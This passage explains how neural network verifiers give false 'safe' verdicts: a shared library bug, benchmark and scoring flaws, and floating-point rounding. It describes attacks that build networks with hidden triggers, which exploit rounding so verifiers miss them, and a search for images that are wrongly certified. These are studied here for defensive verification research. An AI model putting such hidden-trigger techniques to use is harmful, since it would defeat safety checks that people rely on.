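Zhou and colleagues gave αβ-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou 100 seconds per problem. αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT each wrongly reported "safe" on up to 10 of the 20 problems for networks with average pooling, depending on whether they split on inputs or on neurons. The 2023 version of Marabou made the same error on 10 problems for a network with the smooth activation function tanh, and on 19 of 20 for vision transformers, a more complicated kind of image network. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false "safe" verdicts, but neither supported vision transformers.

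αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both compute their bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and outputs the mean of each patch. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, so that patches never overlap. If a network used a different step, auto_LiRPA gave no warning and computed bounds that were wrong. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases, and both verifiers adopted the fix. Marabou's developers suspected a fault in the way it works with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, but the exact cause remains unknown.

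Comparing verifiers with each other can also miss an error in a library they share. An engineer who ran both αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT on such a network would have got the same wrong answer twice, and might have taken the second as confirmation of the first.

A verifier that gives no wrong verdicts on SoundnessBench may still have bugs, because the benchmark exposes a bug only if the verifier finishes its faulty proof within the time limit. For example, PyRAT gave no wrong verdicts on the average-pooling networks, but it also proved none of the ordinary problems on them.

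Zhou and colleagues measured this effect by deliberately adding bugs. In one test, they made αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT analyse a smaller box than the problem specified and tighten the bounds on the hidden neurons by the same factor. The planted counterexamples lie so close to the edge that shrinking the box by slightly over 2 per cent removes them all. Yet the verifiers produced no false "safe" until the factor reached at least 26 per cent, presumably because they timed out at smaller factors.

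In another test, the verifiers randomly discarded some of the new boxes after each split. The benchmark exposed this bug only when they discarded at least 38 per cent. This is probably because each split produces two boxes, so a program that discards a third of them still keeps 1.33 on average. The number of open boxes can keep growing until time runs out, and the program then reports a timeout instead of a false "safe".

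Another test takes less computation and is often more sensitive. ACT, a verifier in the 2026 competition, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the observed values lie within the computed bounds. On the toy network, for example, the first hidden neuron must never exceed its upper bound of 27. A single value outside its bounds reveals a bug, even if the property holds and the proof would never have finished. This test would probably have caught the average-pooling bug on ordinary images. But it can miss a bug that affects only rare inputs, and it cannot detect that a program has lost a box.

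### SoundnessBench in the competition

The 2025 competition included 50 problems from SoundnessBench, a benchmark designed to catch false "safe" verdicts, and αβ-CROWN reported counterexamples for all of them. NeuralSAT answered "unsat", meaning safe, on 12 and CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, on 18. The official scoring counted all 30 of these answers as correct, apparently because the submitted counterexamples fell just short of a violation when the organisers replayed them. With the tolerance of 10^-6, all 30 counted as wrong, and NeuralSAT's total on the benchmark fell from 420 points to −1,500.

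The organisers could avoid this by using the planted counterexamples to decide the correct answer. Kaulen and colleagues propose exploring this approach wherever the answer is known in advance, and the 2026 report repeats the proposal.

αβ-CROWN's perfect result needs some caution too. Huan Zhang, who co-leads its team, is one of SoundnessBench's authors. The benchmark had earlier exposed a bug in his own verifier, so it was hardly designed to flatter it. But the result is weaker evidence that αβ-CROWN would find counterexamples planted by somebody else.

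### Problems from which attacks have removed the violations

Many benchmarks are almost useless for finding false "safe" verdicts because of how their designers chose the problems. The αβ-CROWN team built the competition's vision-transformer benchmark from images for which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps found no counterexample. They also removed images that a simple bounding method could prove safe, and kept 100 images for each of two networks.

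Leaving out problems with easy violations makes sense for comparing how much verifiers can prove, since those problems would only add noise. But it leaves hardly any problems where anyone could expose a false "unsat". In 2025, αβ-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 problems safe, PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67, and nobody found a violation. A program that printed "unsat" 200 times without looking at the networks would have scored 2,000 points, more than αβ-CROWN's 1,250.

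Something similar had already happened by accident in the 2023 competition, when Marabou reported every problem in this benchmark safe. Zhou and colleagues recount that the organisers later found these results unsound because of problems with an external solver. In its description of the benchmark, the team now warns that the benchmark may not reveal such errors.

SoundnessBench also consists of problems on which gradient attacks fail, and the attacks it used were much stronger. It differs in that the locations of its counterexamples are known.

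### Proofs undone by rounding

A verifier whose logic is correct can still produce a false proof if it ignores rounding. Suppose the toy network's domain ends at x = 5.16 and y = 4.92, and the property is again "less than 15". A verifier can find the maximum by evaluating the network at that corner, but rounding there turns the exact output of 15 into 14.999999999999998. The verifier then returns "unsat" even though the corner is a counterexample.

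ReluVal avoids this by outward rounding. Processors can round a result up or down instead of to the nearest number they can store. ReluVal rounds upper bounds up and lower bounds down at every step, so the exact value stays between them. At the corner in the example, the bounds become 14.999999999999998 and 15.000000000000002. The upper bound is no longer below 15, so the verifier cannot report a proof.

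Even a rounding error in the fifteenth decimal place can make a verdict of "safe" wrong, and an adversary can search for the cases where it does. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard attacked a complete verifier that ignored rounding. They searched for images close to the point where the verifier's answer changes, and found some that it certified as robust even though a small change to the image altered the network's answer.

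An adversary who designs the network can also make rounding errors as large as he likes. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 10^16 are 2 apart, so the computer rounds 10^16 + 1 to 10^16 and computes (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 as 0 instead of 1. If the lost 1 switches on some bad behaviour, and a later weight multiplies it by 1,000, the verifier can miss an effect of 1,000.

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori et al., 2021) uses this kind of effect to build networks with a hidden trigger that changes the network's answer but that the verifier misses. The paper suggests adding tiny random changes to the weights before verification as a possible defence, because they disrupt the exact cancellations that the trick needs. Outward rounding is a more systematic defence. It would put 10^16 + 1 between 10^16 and 10^16 + 2. Subtracting 10^16 would then give a range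 from 0 to 2, so the verifier could not rule out the signal.

Even outward rounding guarantees a proof only for the exact mathematical function. The network running on an aircraft rounds its own results and may add numbers in a different order from the verifier. Suppose the verifier computes (10^16 − 10^16) + 1. Every step is exact, so it correctly proves that the result is 1. If the deployed network instead computes (1 − 10^16) + 10^16, rounding makes the result 0, which is outside the proved bounds.

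In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently depending on the order and precision of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They also argue that bounding what a deployed network computes is much harder than bounding the function it would compute in exact arithmetic.

For ordinary networks, a cruder solution may be enough. A verifier can add an allowance for rounding error at every neuron and report a proof only if the margin is large enough to absorb it. When a computer adds n products, in any order, the rounding error is at most about n times the format's relative precision times the sum of the products' absolute values. For a neuron with 50 inputs in 32-bit arithmetic, this is about three millionths of that sum. In a network with terms of 10^16 and −10^16, the allowance would be enormous, and the verifier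 would correctly return "unknown". The allowances accumulate from layer to layer, so a deep network needs a larger margin.

Verifiers account for this to different degrees. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic, but in their 2026 description they limit the claim to ordinary processors, and PyRAT's competition entry ran on a machine with a graphics card. αβ-CROWN can calculate with either 32-bit or 64-bit numbers.

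In 2025, PyRAT reported two indoor-camera problems as safe, although near-miss counterexamples existed for both. A near miss cannot refute a proof, so these counterexamples do not show that PyRAT's proofs were wrong.

### Checking the proof instead of the program

An engineer would not have to trust the verifier if it supplied a proof that a much simpler program could check. For the toy network, such a proof can be very short. To show that the output never exceeds 20, the verifier multiplies the bound y ≤ 5 by 2 and adds it to the bound x ≤ 6, which gives x + 2y ≤ 16. The checker only has to confirm that the multipliers are not negative and that the sum is right, and it can use exact fractions.

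If a ReLU can be either active or zero, the proof splits into cases, each with its own multipliers. The checker must also confirm that the cases cover the whole domain. These checks would expose a verifier that had skipped a box or computed wrong bounds for a layer.

Rounding errors in the verifier usually weaken such a proof only slightly. Suppose the proof also has a multiplier for each neuron's equation, and rounding changes the first neuron's multiplier from 1 to 1.000001. The terms no longer cancel completely, but the checker can bound what is left from the known ranges of the neuron and the inputs. It then proves a limit of 16.000016 instead of 16, still well below 20. Only a property with almost no margin, such as "at most 16", needs exact multipliers.

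Isac, Barrett and colleagues added proofs of this kind to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). They reported that producing proofs succeeded in almost all their ACAS Xu tests and slowed the verifier only slightly. But Zhou and colleagues point out that such a method works only for the verifier it was built for. The fastest verifiers combine many techniques for tightening bounds, often on graphics cards, and to produce a proof, each technique has to record enough information to check its steps.

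The proofs can also be very large, because each piece of the domain needs its own part of the proof. If a proof stored a 64-bit multiplier for each of an ACAS Xu network's 300 ReLUs on every piece, the 621,592 pieces from ReluVal's run on property 1 would take up about 1.5 gigabytes, and DCut's 17,532 pieces about 42 megabytes. Checking the proofs in exact arithmetic also takes time, although the checker does not have to repeat the search that found the pieces.

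Checkable proofs may become more important as AI systems write more of the verifiers. Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Ladner and colleagues credit it with 1,947 "unsat" answers in the regular track and list no incorrect results for it. The lack of incorrect results shows only that no other program produced a valid counterexample to any of those answers. With a proof checker, it would matter much less who or what had written the verifier, because only the checker's code would need careful review.
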